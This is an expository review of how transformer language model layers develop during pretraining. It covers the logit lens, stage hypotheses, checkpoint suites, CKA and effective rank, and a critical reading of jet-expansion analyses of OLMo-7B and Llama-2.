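# How the Layers of a Transformer Language Model Change During Pretraining

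## What does a layer do, and what can checkpoints show?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The text passes through a stack of layers that share the same structure but have different weights. Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them over a hundred thousand steps or more, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. This procedure doesn't assign a role to any particular layer, but the layers of a trained model differ a great deal. Removing the first one ruins the output, while removing one from the middle often changes little. Researchers trace how these differences arise by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at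 different points in its training.

### The residual stream and the logit lens

The model begins by looking up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every vocabulary entry (1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2). The layers then modify this vector. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, giving some of them more weight than others. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector that came in; both add to it. With h_l for the state after layer l, and g_l for everything the layer computes, this gives

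```
h_l = h_(l-1) + g_l(h_(l-1))
```

The running state h is the residual stream, with one vector per token position, and the added term is the layer's write. Stacking the equation from the embedding h_0 up to the last layer L gives

```
h_L = h_0 + g_1(h_0) + g_2(h_1) + ... + g_L(h_(L-1))
```

so the final state is the embedding plus the sum of all the writes. The terms are not independent, since every write after the first depends on the writes below it.

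To get a prediction, the model normalises the final state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which yields one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Every intermediate state has the same width as the final one, so nothing prevents anyone from applying this last step early. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did so and named the technique the logit lens:

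```
p_l = softmax( W_U · LN_f(h_l) )
```

Here LN_f is the model's final normalisation. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* that using this formula amounts to assuming that the layers after l add nothing.

The blog post's main example applies the lens to GPT-2 as it processes the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token is "oreceptor" in some intermediate layers and becomes "oregressive", the correct continuation, in later ones. After "model with 175", the top token is "million" in intermediate layers and a comma in the final output, though the abstract continues with "billion". The lens therefore shows how the layers approach the model's own output, whether or not that output is correct. The earliest layers often give nonsense, later layers give words of the right part of speech, and the layers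 after those give something close to the final prediction.

It is not obvious that the lens should work, because a layer could rotate the whole vector without losing information, and the unembedding would then produce gibberish. The blog post's explanation is that a network whose layers only add to its state is unlikely to change coordinates partway through. This is only a tendency, so if the lens doesn't show the answer at some layer, that is weak evidence that the layer's state lacks it. The evidence is even weaker at early checkpoints, where the unembedding itself is only partly trained.

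### Four stages in a finished model

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, describe what the layers do once training is over. They examined 16 models from five families, with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they either deleted one layer, so that the residual stream passed through unchanged, or swapped two adjacent layers. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top-1 accuracy, and interventions at the two ends of the stack did most of the damage. The researchers inferred from this pattern and several other measurements that the layers work in four successive stages.

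The first is detokenization, in which early layers join fragments into units. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which one model's tokenizer splits into "Libert" and "arian"; some neurons in that model respond to the whole word. Lad and colleagues found that attention in early layers falls mostly on nearby tokens. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, they identified a single attention head in layer 2 that moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece.

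The next stage is feature engineering, in which the middle layers build up descriptions of meaning without yet moving far towards a particular next token. The evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states to detect whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. Its accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. This pattern is consistent across model families, but the effect is modest, as every model plotted stays below 65 per cent on a task where guessing gives 50.

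Prediction ensembling begins about halfway through the layers. The logit lens shows the distribution over next tokens narrowing and moving closer to the final one, and "prediction neurons" become common. These are MLP neurons whose output weights, multiplied by the unembedding, strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens. In the last stage, residual sharpening, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of a small set of tokens, become more common than prediction neurons, and the MLP outputs grow larger. Lad and colleagues also ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the later half made the output distribution narrower than in the unmodified model, which fits the idea that late layers sharpen the prediction.

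The clearest contrary evidence concerns the fourth stage. Curth and colleagues applied the logit lens to short family stories that end in a question about kinship ("Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's…"). In every model they tried, the lens gave very high probability to kinship words from around two thirds of the way up, in line with the first stages. In almost all of them, however, that probability fell in the final layers and the distribution became broader. The most extreme case was Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, whose accuracy on the longest chains fell from as much as 50 per cent in intermediate layers to 10 per cent at the output. Curth and colleagues attribute part of this drop to a prompt format the model was not tuned for, but "sharpening" may still be too narrow a name for what the last layers do.

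Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate, allow that several stages may share a layer, and note that individual tokens may take different routes from the average. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), the version published at NeurIPS, calls the scheme "a hypothesis" in its abstract. The hypothesis covers only trained models, and none of the measurements were taken partway through training, so we can't infer the order in which the stages form from their order in depth.

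### One guess refined, or steps that need each other

The same facts about depth have two competing interpretations. In the first, often called iterative inference, every layer moves the same running guess slightly closer to the answer. The blog post on the logit lens gives a reason to expect this. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. A change of size 1 made by one layer has a penalty of 1, while the same change split equally among ten layers has a penalty of only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Weight decay therefore favors spreading work across layers, and a model built that way should survive the loss of any single layer, as deleting most middle layers individually suggests.

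On the second reading, layers carry out distinct operations, and later layers depend on what earlier ones produced. The same blog post describes a case that fits this reading better than the first. Given a text that opens "Sometimes, when people say plasma" and later repeats the phrase up to "people say", GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word does not appear in the lens until the very last layers, so there is no early guess to refine.

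Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tested the two readings more directly by rearranging the middle layers of Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, without retraining. When they skipped the middle layers, reversed them, shuffled them or ran them in parallel and averaged the results, performance on most benchmarks declined gradually. A middle layer can therefore use states it never received in training, which suggests that these layers share one representation space. When they instead replaced the middle layers with copies of the central one, performance dropped sharply towards chance and was worse than when they skipped the layers, so the middle layers do different things even though they may share a space.

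Changing the order of the layers also hurt performance on grade-school mathematics problems far more than on common-sense sentence completion, and performance on the mathematics problems collapsed when the layers ran in parallel. Curth and colleagues report that some of the larger models reach plausible answers several layers sooner on short chains of kinship than on long ones, although they cite two studies from 2025 that found no such link between difficulty and depth. Both readings are probably true of the same network for different inputs. Single-layer deletion, the most common test, tends to favour the first reading because it cannot isolate what layers compute only as a group.

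### Checkpoint suites

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one step of training. Developers already save checkpoints to recover from crashes. A checkpoint suite is a published series of them, preferably with the training data in its original order. Much of the research on layers uses three suites.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes for this purpose. They trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of mainly English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses a later extension of this family, with models as small as 14 million parameters. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, released the Allen Institute for AI's models, trained on about seven times as much text as Pythia. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) describes the LLM360 project's Amber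 model, which follows the architecture of Meta's first LLaMA model.

| Suite | Parameters (layers) | Training tokens | Tokens per step | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M (6), 160M (12), 410M (24), 1B (16), 1.4B (24), 2.8B (32), 6.9B (32), 12B (36) | 300 billion | 2.1 million | 154 per model: step 0, powers of two from 1 to 512, then every 1,000 steps |
| OLMo | 1B (16), 7B (32) | 2 trillion; 2.46 trillion | about 4 million | hundreds |
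| Amber | 6.7B (32) | 1.26 trillion | about 4.6 million | 360, about 3.5 billion tokens apart |

The layer and step numbers in the table can't always be compared directly between models. Layer 12 is three quarters of the way up the 1-billion-parameter Pythia but halfway up the 410-million-parameter one, which has more layers, so comparisons between models usually use relative depth. The number of tokens per step also varies. Step 1,000 is 2.1 billion tokens into a Pythia run. In OLMo-2 7B, a successor to OLMo, it is about 4.2 billion, based on the pairs of steps and token counts in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025).

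Checkpoint spacing matters most at the start of training. By the point where Amber's first chunk of data ends, the Pythia series already has twelve checkpoints, eleven of them from the first 1.1 billion tokens. Amber's learning-rate warm-up, the opening phase in which the size of the weight updates gradually rises, lasts 2,000 steps, or roughly 9 billion tokens, and includes only two of Amber's 360 checkpoints. Suppose some property of a layer drops sharply by step 200 and has recovered by step 900. Pythia's checkpoints at steps 128, 256 and 512 would show the dip, but a series with no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000 would miss it.

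Researchers often use only some of the released checkpoints to save computation. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples several families roughly every 20 billion tokens. That may be enough to show the order in which skills appear over a trillion tokens, but one such interval is about as long as the whole warm-up of the original OLMo-7B. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) keeps Pythia's steps 1, 2, 4 and so on but starts its OLMo-2 7B series at step 1,000, so it shows early training in less detail for OLMo-2 than for Pythia. Newer releases have a little more early coverage, though still fewer checkpoints than Pythia in the first thousand steps. OLMo-2 7B has a checkpoint after 1 billion tokens, which *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses as its starting point. The 1-billion-parameter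 OLMo-2 has a separate early-training release, used in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), with 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000.

### Effective rank and CKA

Comparing checkpoints requires numbers that summarise thousands of dimensions, and two of them recur throughout this literature. Effective rank measures how many directions a matrix, or a cloud of activation vectors, really uses. It starts from the singular values, which give the extent of the matrix along each of its principal directions. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares p_i, and then compute

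```
effective rank = exp( - Σ p_i ln p_i )
```

Three equal singular values give shares of one third each and an effective rank of exactly 3. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and an effective rank of about 1.9, although the ordinary rank is still 3. Some papers square the singular values first, which lowers the effective rank in the second example to about 1.2. Effective ranks from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

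Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. Put the activations in matrices X and Y, with one row per input, and subtract the mean from every column. The linear version is

```
CKA(X, Y) = ||YᵀX||² / ( ||XᵀX|| · ||YᵀY|| )
```

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Take four inputs that one layer places at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If a second layer rotates this cross by a quarter turn and doubles its size, CKA is 1, since the inputs still stand in the same relation to one another. If the second layer keeps only the first coordinate, the numerator is 4 and the denominator √8 × 2, so CKA is about 0.71. Two layers that each keep a different coordinate score 0.

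Lad and colleagues computed CKA between all pairs of layers and found blocks of neighbouring layers with similar arrangements, which is part of their evidence for stages. CKA can also compare one layer at two checkpoints. Rotation does not change CKA, which is useful for this comparison, but two versions of a layer with a CKA of 1 can still give entirely different results under the logit lens, which depends on fixed directions.

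### Four meanings of "role"

A paper that assigns a role to a layer may be describing any of four things, and the tests for them can give conflicting results. The first is what the layer's state contains. Researchers test this with a probe, but because the residual stream carries everything forward, a probe on layer 12 may be detecting something that layer 3 wrote. The second is what the layer itself writes. Researchers measure the write's size relative to the incoming state, its direction, or the tokens it promotes. A large write can mostly cancel what is already there, as with the suppression neurons.

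Third, "what a layer does" can mean what the model does worse without it. Deleting the layer tests this directly, but the result can be ambiguous. Without the first layer, the rest of the network receives states unlike any it received in training, and some of the damage comes from that mismatch. If deleting a layer does no harm, that may only mean that other layers compensated.

The last is what later layers use. Curth and colleagues test this by causal patching. They run the model on a story and on a copy with one relationship changed, so that the predicted answer changes too. Then they take the state at one token and one layer from the original run, insert it into the altered run, and run the remaining layers. The score is the share of the lost preference for the original answer that patching restores. If the original answer leads the new one by 4 logits in the original run, trails it by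 2 in the altered run, and leads by 1 after patching, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or one half. A high score at the changed word means that later layers still draw on that position for the answer. A probe cannot establish this, because it would detect the relationship whether or not later layers used it.

The four can also change at different times during training. A layer's writes might barely change between two checkpoints while removing the layer becomes much more damaging, because the layers above it have come to depend on those writes.

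## What can be learned from the weights alone, without data or retraining?

Testing a layer's role with a probe requires text and training the probe. Deletion and patching require text but no training, and some methods of analyzing what a layer writes to the residual stream require only the model's parameters. These differences matter when researchers compare dozens of checkpoints, because results can depend on the text or the probe's training as well as on the model.

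### Three classes of method

A weights-only method computes its result from the model's parameters, without passing any text through the model. Some of these methods summarise a matrix in one number, such as its norm or rank. Others compute which next tokens a component would favour after each token in the vocabulary. The results can't depend on a choice of test sentences. They can show what a component would do with a given vector, but not how often the component receives such a vector or how much the model's output depends on the component's response.

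Frozen-model methods, such as the logit lens, CKA, layer deletion and causal patching, run text through an unchanged model and fit nothing new. They show how the model operates, but only on that text. *Logic Before Language* (2026), which studies models trained on formal derivations before language, uses both frozen-model and weights-only measures. It runs 15,000 samples of web text through the model, keeps the state of each sample's last token at every layer, and computes CKA and a version of effective rank from these activations. It also computes the stable rank of the weight matrices, a related measure that needs no samples. The two kinds of rank can differ because a matrix may respond to many directions while the sampled text uses only a few of them.

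A fitted method trains an extra component on the model's activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trains probes at 19 checkpoints between steps 1 and 143,000 to recover n-gram statistics, which describe how often short sequences of tokens occur. For two adjacent tokens these statistics obey

```
log p(next | previous) = log p(next) + PMI(next; previous)
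```

where PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the change in log-probability that comes from knowing the previous token. Suppose "least" makes up 0.02 per cent of a text but 4 per cent of the tokens that follow "at". Its PMI with "at" is then ln 200, or about 5.3. Separate probes for the two terms can distinguish a model that has learned which tokens are frequent from one that has learned which tokens go together. For the final checkpoint, the paper gives the best probe score across all layers, which establishes that some layer carries the statistic but not which one.

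Probes can find information in any direction of the residual stream, so unlike the logit lens, they do not rely on an unembedding that is only partly trained at early checkpoints. But the result also depends on the probe. If the score rises between two checkpoints, the information may be new, or it may only have become easier for this type of probe to extract. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains crosscoders on pretraining checkpoints. A crosscoder maps the activations of several models into one shared set of features, so a researcher can follow a feature from one checkpoint to the next. The same caution applies here, because fitting determines how the crosscoder divides the activations into features.

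Weights can be read without data, but interpreting them may still require it. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) trains a three-layer attention model on simple stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and compares the weights at successive checkpoints with those predicted from the leading terms of the training gradient. After 30 passes through the data, the cosine similarity was still at least 0.9 for every set of weights. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.) This is unusually strong evidence, because the theory specifies in advance what the weights should look like. However, its predictions depend on the training text, and the model is far smaller than any in the checkpoint suites.

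### Splitting a network into paths

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general way to isolate parts of a model's computation without data. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The method treats attention and the MLP as separate blocks, so a 32-layer model has 64 blocks.

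They begin with a simplified network in which every block is linear and there is no final normalisation. Block j multiplies its input by a matrix A_j and adds the result to the residual stream, which amounts to multiplying the stream by (I + A_j), where I is the identity matrix. With E for the embedding and U for the unembedding, the whole network is

```
f = U (I + A_L) ... (I + A_2)(I + A_1) E
```

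To multiply out the brackets, one picks either I or A_j from each. Picking I means that the signal passes the block by, and picking A_j means that it goes through. With two choices at each of L blocks, the product becomes a sum of 2^L terms, one for every subset S of the blocks:

```
f = Σ_S  U ( Π_(j in S) A_j ) E
```

Each term is one route from input to output, and the terms add up exactly to the network. A network of two blocks with a single number in its stream makes this concrete. Let the input be 1 and let the blocks have gains of 0.5 and 0.2. The first block writes 0.5, which brings the stream to 1.5. The second block writes 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, so the output is 1.8. The four paths contribute

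```
1.8 = 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1
```

The term 1 corresponds to the path that skips both blocks, 0.5 to the path through the first block only, 0.2 to the path through the second only, and 0.1 (0.5 × 0.2) to the path through both. With 64 blocks, the sum has about 18 billion billion terms, so in practice researchers select a few paths of interest.

Real blocks are nonlinear, so a block's response to a sum is not the sum of its responses to the parts. The second block mixes the original input with what the first block adds to it, and multiplying out brackets no longer separates the two.

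### Jets and the remainder

Chen and colleagues deal with this by using jets, which are truncated Taylor series. A Taylor series describes a function near a chosen point, the centre, through the function's value and derivatives there. For a function of one variable, the jet of order k with centre c is

```
J^k f(c)(x) = f(c) + f'(c)(x - c) + ... + f^(k)(c)(x - c)^k / k!
```

The zeroth-order jet keeps only f(c), the first-order jet adds the slope, and so on. The centre c can be a function of the model's input, such as the output of an earlier block, so the expansion of one block can feed into the expansion of the next.

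Now suppose that the stream entering a block is a sum of parts, x_1 to x_N. Chen and colleagues use each part as a centre and give it a jet weight w_i. The jet weights are not model parameters. They are non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and so the result is a convex combination of jets:

```
f(x_1 + ... + x_N) ≈ Σ_i w_i J^k f(x_i)
```

This step is possible because the jet weights sum to 1, so f(y) equals Σ w_i f(y) for any y. One can then replace each copy of f(y) with a Taylor series around a different centre. The error depends on how far each centre lies from the full sum, and that distance may be large when a single write is only a small part of the stream.

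To see the size of the problem, change the second block in the example so that it writes 0.2x² instead of 0.2x. The stream is still 1.5 when it reaches this block, so the true write is 0.2 × 2.25 = 0.45 and the output is 1.95. The two parts of the stream are 1 and 0.5. At order zero, the block's responses to them separately are 0.2 and 0.05, and with jet weights of one half each they contribute

```
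0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125
```

That leaves 0.325 of the true 0.45 unexplained. Different jet weights help only a little, since putting all the weight on the larger part explains just 0.2 of the total. (A strict zeroth-order version of the algorithm also applies the jet weights to the parts that bypass the block, which makes the remainder even larger.) With equal weights, halving the two separate responses accounts for 0.125 of the 0.325. The other 0.2 arises only when the two parts act together, and neither zeroth-order term contains it.

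The algorithm computes the remainder at each block by subtracting the expanded terms from the true result. It then uses the terms as centres for the next expansion and finishes with the decoder, which consists of the final normalisation and the unembedding. The outcome is

```
model output = sum of the selected jet paths + remainder
```

This equation is always exact, because the remainder is defined as whatever the paths leave out. It is therefore equivalent to the model only if the remainder is included. Chen and colleagues say that they offer no approximation guarantee and that the expansion isn't unique. They leave the order and the jet weights for the user to choose.

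Raising the order can shrink the remainder, but it also makes the terms harder to interpret. In the example, first-order jets around 1 and 0.5 give 0.4 and 0.25, whose average is 0.325, so the remainder shrinks to 0.125. Second-order jets leave no remainder because the block is a quadratic, but each equals the full write of 0.45, so the two contributions are identical halves of it. A zeroth-order term is easy to interpret because it depends only on its own centre, whereas a higher-order term also depends on the rest of the stream.

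Chen and colleagues prove that a first-order expansion can be exact for networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the ReLU's input is 3 + (−1), the first-order jet around 3 gives the right answer, 2, and should receive all the weight. If the input is 3 + (−4), the answer is 0, and all the weight has to move to the jet around −4. The expansion is exact because new jet weights are chosen for each input. The proof does not cover transformers, which also contain normalisation and attention.

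### The logit lens as a special case

The logit lens is the zeroth-order jet of the decoder, with the state after layer l as its centre. Write Dec for the decoder, h_l for the intermediate state and h_L for the final one. The first-order expansion is

```
Dec(h_L) ≈ Dec(h_l) + Dec'(h_l)(h_L - h_l)
```

and dropping the second term leaves the logit lens. This gives a precise form to the earlier point that the lens treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing. Chen and colleagues show that deleting a block is a zeroth-order expansion too, with the state from further upstream as the centre.

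Keeping the first-order term produces the iterative jet lens. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the ordinary (zeroth-order) logit lens performs badly. For the input "new simple neural architecture, the Transformer", its top token is "Supporters" at every position through the first 20 of 32 layers. The first-order lens gives the model's own final token at five of the eight positions from the first layer onwards. Chen and colleagues suggest that higher orders capture the indirect effects of early layers. A simpler possible explanation is that the first-order term contains h_L, the state after all the layers have run. Finding the final token at layer 1 is therefore no evidence that the model had reached it by then, so the logit lens is safer for judging when a prediction forms.

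Jet lenses run on sentences, so they are frozen-model methods. When gradient descent chooses the jet weights for each input, they are close to fitted methods. To measure the remainder, Chen and colleagues take the cosine similarity between the expansion's logits and the model's. Averaged over 100 sentences, it usually lies between 0.85 and 1. A high similarity doesn't guarantee the same top token. In one plotted first-order example from GPT-2, the similarity rounds to 1.000, but the expansion and the model agree on the top token at only one of eight positions. This can happen when the logits of all tokens share a large common component, which pushes the cosine towards 1 but doesn't affect which token ranks first.

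### Jet bi-grams and the roles of single MLPs

The weights-only part of the work concerns paths short enough to evaluate on every possible input. A path that avoids all attention blocks depends only on the current token, because only attention brings in information from earlier positions. A researcher can therefore tabulate the path's score for every pair of current and next tokens. A jet bi-gram is one entry in this table, a pair of successive tokens with its score.

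Chen and colleagues use two kinds of path. The direct path goes from the embedding straight to the decoder and skips every layer. The other kind passes through exactly one MLP:

```
direct path:    scores(x) = U · LN_f( E[x] )
path via MLP l: scores(x) = U · LN_f( MLP_l( E[x] ) )
```

Here E[x] is the embedding of token x, and MLP_l includes the normalisation of its own input. Passing the whole embedding matrix through these operations as a single batch fills the table, which has about 2.5 billion pairs for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Softmax then turns each row into probabilities. Chen and colleagues ran these calculations on servers with 128 CPUs and a terabyte of memory. Tri-grams, which need a path through one attention block, require much more computation because a full table would have about 127 trillion entries.

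To assign a role to an MLP, the researchers check whether its representative pairs have something in common. The path through MLP 3 of OLMo-7B, for instance, favours pairs that add "-ing" to the current token. The researchers then remove the MLP from the full model, run the model on the relevant context and record the change in the expected token's logit.

| Model | MLP | What its path promotes | Change in logit after removal |
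|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1 | -ly; else | −4.19; −3.35 |
| OLMo-7B | 3 | -ing | −0.58 |
| OLMo-7B | 9 | -'t | −9.73 |
| OLMo-7B | 17 | than | −4.26 |
| OLMo-7B | 19 | -s | −7.42 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6 | -ing | −14.61 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 | -es | −3.55 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18 | -ing; -ity | −9.69; −11.93 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19 | -ly | −9.14 |

Every logit in the table falls, as the assigned roles predict. The roles and MLPs don't match one to one, since two MLPs in Llama-2-7B promote "-ing" and MLP 1 in OLMo-7B appears to have two roles. The ablations are also weaker evidence than the large drops make them seem, because only differences between logits affect the prediction. If the score for "-ly" fell by 9 and the scores of all other tokens did too, the prediction would not change. The table covers only the expected tokens, and it would be more convincing if it also showed the change for unrelated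 endings or the effect of removing a different MLP.

For the deeper MLPs, the bi-gram table may also describe responses to inputs they hardly ever get. The path for MLP 19, for example, gives it a bare token embedding as input, but in the running model it receives a residual stream to which all the earlier layers have added their writes. The ablation results suggest that the two situations have something in common for these MLPs, but the table covers only five of OLMo-7B's 32 MLPs.

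The evidence for attention heads is weaker still. From jet tri-grams in the first attention block of OLMo-7B, Chen and colleagues identified heads for LaTeX and mathematics ("Lemma let s"), for dates, and for phrases such as "for … purposes" and "into account". Removing these heads lowers the relevant logits by 0.0001 to 0.157. They attribute the small effects partly to overdetermination (other components can produce the same result) and partly to having selected paths that skip the MLPs. Effects this small could also mean that a head contributes almost nothing to its phrase.

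### OLMo-7B over 555,000 steps

Chen and colleagues extracted jet bi-grams from checkpoints of OLMo-7B across 555,000 steps, or about 2.46 trillion tokens. The five highest-scoring pairs at six of these checkpoints were:

| Rank | Step 0 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 555,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | immortal | 's | at least | `&amp` | `&amp` | `&amp` |
| 2 | ICUirling | at least | 's | at least | its own | its own |
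| 3 | ords architect | its own | `&amp` | its own | their own | their own |
| 4 | yaml Adam | okerly | your own | your own | at least | his own |
| 5 | 231 next | VENT thanks | its own | their own | your own | make sure |

At step 0 the pairs are arbitrary because the starting weights are random. One random pair, "VENT thanks", still ranks fifth after 100,000 steps and 442 billion tokens, although Chen and colleagues describe such pairs as quickly suppressed. By step 200,000 the top ten consists mostly of ordinary phrases, which the researchers take as a sign of maturity.

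The scores of individual pairs change in different ways. "At least" rises early, tops the list at step 200,000 and falls to eighth place by the end. "Make sure" enters the top ten only at step 300,000, climbs to fifth, and its score is still increasing when training stops. The pair `&amp`, from HTML code, rises gradually and then levels off. Chen and colleagues relate these differences to how exclusively the members of each pair occur together. In web text, "&" and "amp" nearly always do. "At" has many possible continuations, so the model may first score "least" too high and then lower the score as it trains on more of them. "Make" can precede many words and "sure" can follow many, and pairs of this type took longest to learn. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of pairs, and Chen and colleagues say only "perhaps" about "at least".

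To follow more than a few pairs, Chen and colleagues compute a hit ratio, the share of a checkpoint's 1,000 highest-scoring pairs that are also among the final checkpoint's top 1,000. OLMo-7B's training loss improves only slightly after the first 50,000 steps, but its hit ratio continues to grow steadily. They conclude that the model keeps changing in ways that barely affect the loss, and they compare this to grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after its training loss has levelled off.

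The first half of that conclusion is sound. The comparison to grokking is not well supported, because the hit ratio doesn't measure generalisation or any other kind of quality. It compares each checkpoint with the final one, so it has to reach 1 at the end whether or not the final pairs are good. Even weights that drifted at random would tend to produce a rising curve, since late checkpoints resemble the end of a run more than early ones do. Comparing with a second training run from a different random start would avoid this circularity.

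A comparison with the corpus would avoid it too, and Chen and colleagues do make one. For the top 1,000 pairs, they multiply the probability that the direct path gives the second token by the frequency of the first token in Dolma, the text on which OLMo was trained, and add up the products:

```
total mass = Σ  P_path(second | first) · P_Dolma(first)
```

If "at" made up 0.5 per cent of the corpus and the path gave "least" a probability of 0.4 after it, the pair would contribute 0.002. The total grows over training, but only to roughly 0.02. This measure is no longer data-free, as it needs token counts from the training corpus, and it uses those counts only to weight the first token. It can show that the path puts more probability on a certain set of pairs, but not that the path's probability for "least" after "at" matches how often "least" follows "at" in the text.

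All jet bi-grams also leave out attention, which limits what we can infer from a falling score. As the model learns to use context, it might predict "least" from several earlier words and rely less on the preceding "at". The score of "at least" could then drop even though the full model predicts the phrase better. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites work by Chang and colleagues, who trained a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 from five random starts. The full models' predictions first came to resemble the frequencies of single tokens and later those of progressively longer sequences, but a jet bi-gram table covers only sequences of two tokens.

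Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 version that the remainder for bi-gram paths can be large, because the full model does much more than predict from one token. They argue that a path can be informative even if it explains only a small part of the behaviour, just as a few frequencies from a Fourier transform can help diagnose a faulty circuit. In the slides for their ICLR talk, they make the stronger claim that zeroth- or first-order expansions are enough to trace training dynamics. The OLMo-7B results support this if "trace" means detecting that something is still changing, but they don't show how much of the model's behaviour changes with it.

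Fine-tuning provides a better test, because researchers know what the model was trained on. Chen and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with two versions that Meta had trained further on code. The Python version's top 1,000 pairs include `**kwargs`, a common Python expression, and "Assertions", so the method detects a known change without a code benchmark. They also examined Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta tuned with human feedback. It scores 0 on a toxicity benchmark where the base model scores 21.25, but the jet bi-gram mass of a list of toxic pairs falls only 2 per cent, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. Chen and colleagues infer that the tuning masks toxic associations without erasing them. The mass alone can't establish this, because the tuning might act through attention, which the path omits. A test that does use data gives better support. The chat model still produced toxic text for 84 per cent of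 the hardest prompts, compared with 88 per cent for the base model.

The OLMo-7B curves don't distinguish one layer from another, which is their main limitation for studying how layers develop. The mass curve is based on the direct path, which skips every layer, so it describes how the embedding and the unembedding come to fit together. The 2026 version adds a plot of refusal-related pairs for each MLP, but its pretraining study repeats the 2024 results, and neither version follows the path through a single MLP from checkpoint to checkpoint. The method would allow this, because the calculation that found "-ing" in MLP 3 of the finished model could be repeated at each checkpoint to show at which step the pattern first appeared there.

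### Reading first-layer attention from the weights

The jet bi-grams leave out attention, but the weights of the first attention block can also be interpreted on their own. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues used these weights to study detokenization, the stage at which early layers join word fragments. They analyzed the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

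An attention head computes a score for every earlier position j as seen from the current position i, and the softmax function turns these scores into attention weights. In later layers, the states at i and j depend on the whole preceding text. In the first layer of GPT-2, each state is just a token embedding e plus a position embedding p, a learned vector that marks the place in the sequence. Normalisation divides this sum by σ, the standard deviation of its entries. The score is then

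```
score(i, j) = x_i W x_jᵀ + b x_jᵀ      with  x = (e + p) / σ
```

where W and b combine the head's weights with the fixed parts of the normalisation. Substituting e + p for both states and multiplying out gives six terms. One compares the two tokens, one compares the two positions, and two compare a token with a position. The last two come from b and depend only on the earlier token or only on its position. The split is exact, although σ still depends on the token and the position together.

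The token comparison is the term most relevant to joining fragments. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and computed this term for all 50,257 possible earlier tokens. For "iens", head 7 gives its two highest scores to " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Korea" the top token is " North", for " Einstein" it is " Albert", and for " chloride" the top eight include aluminium, copper and sodium. Head 1 instead gives its highest scores to copies of the current token, which would not help to assemble a word.

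The researchers then tested whether pairs that occur together get high scores. For each head they computed an AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a pair drawn from a corpus of web text outscores a random pair. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC is 0.88 for head 7 and 0.81 for head 11, but only 0.40 for head 1 and 0.29 for head 5. The attention scores come from the weights alone, but this test also needs bi-gram counts, much as the mass calculation for OLMo-7B needs token counts.

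Fragments of a word are also neighbours, so a head that joins them should favour nearby positions. Two of the six terms produce this bias. The term that depends only on the earlier position increases almost steadily along the sequence. Since a token can't attend to later positions, its highest score from this term is always close by. The term that compares the two positions is wavy, but it is also high for near neighbours. After the softmax, the sum of the two terms concentrates attention on the last few tokens. GPT-2 had no built-in preference for nearby tokens and learned this one during training.

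To check the prediction, Kamoda and colleagues ran the model on real text and averaged the attention from position 500. Head 7 behaved much as the position terms predict, but head 1 did not. They attribute the mismatch to head 1's token-comparison scores, which range more widely than its position scores and so override them. They also removed each term in turn, measured how much the attention weights changed, and found that the term for the earlier token alone was important too. In head 7, this term has a correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so rare tokens attract more attention than common ones.

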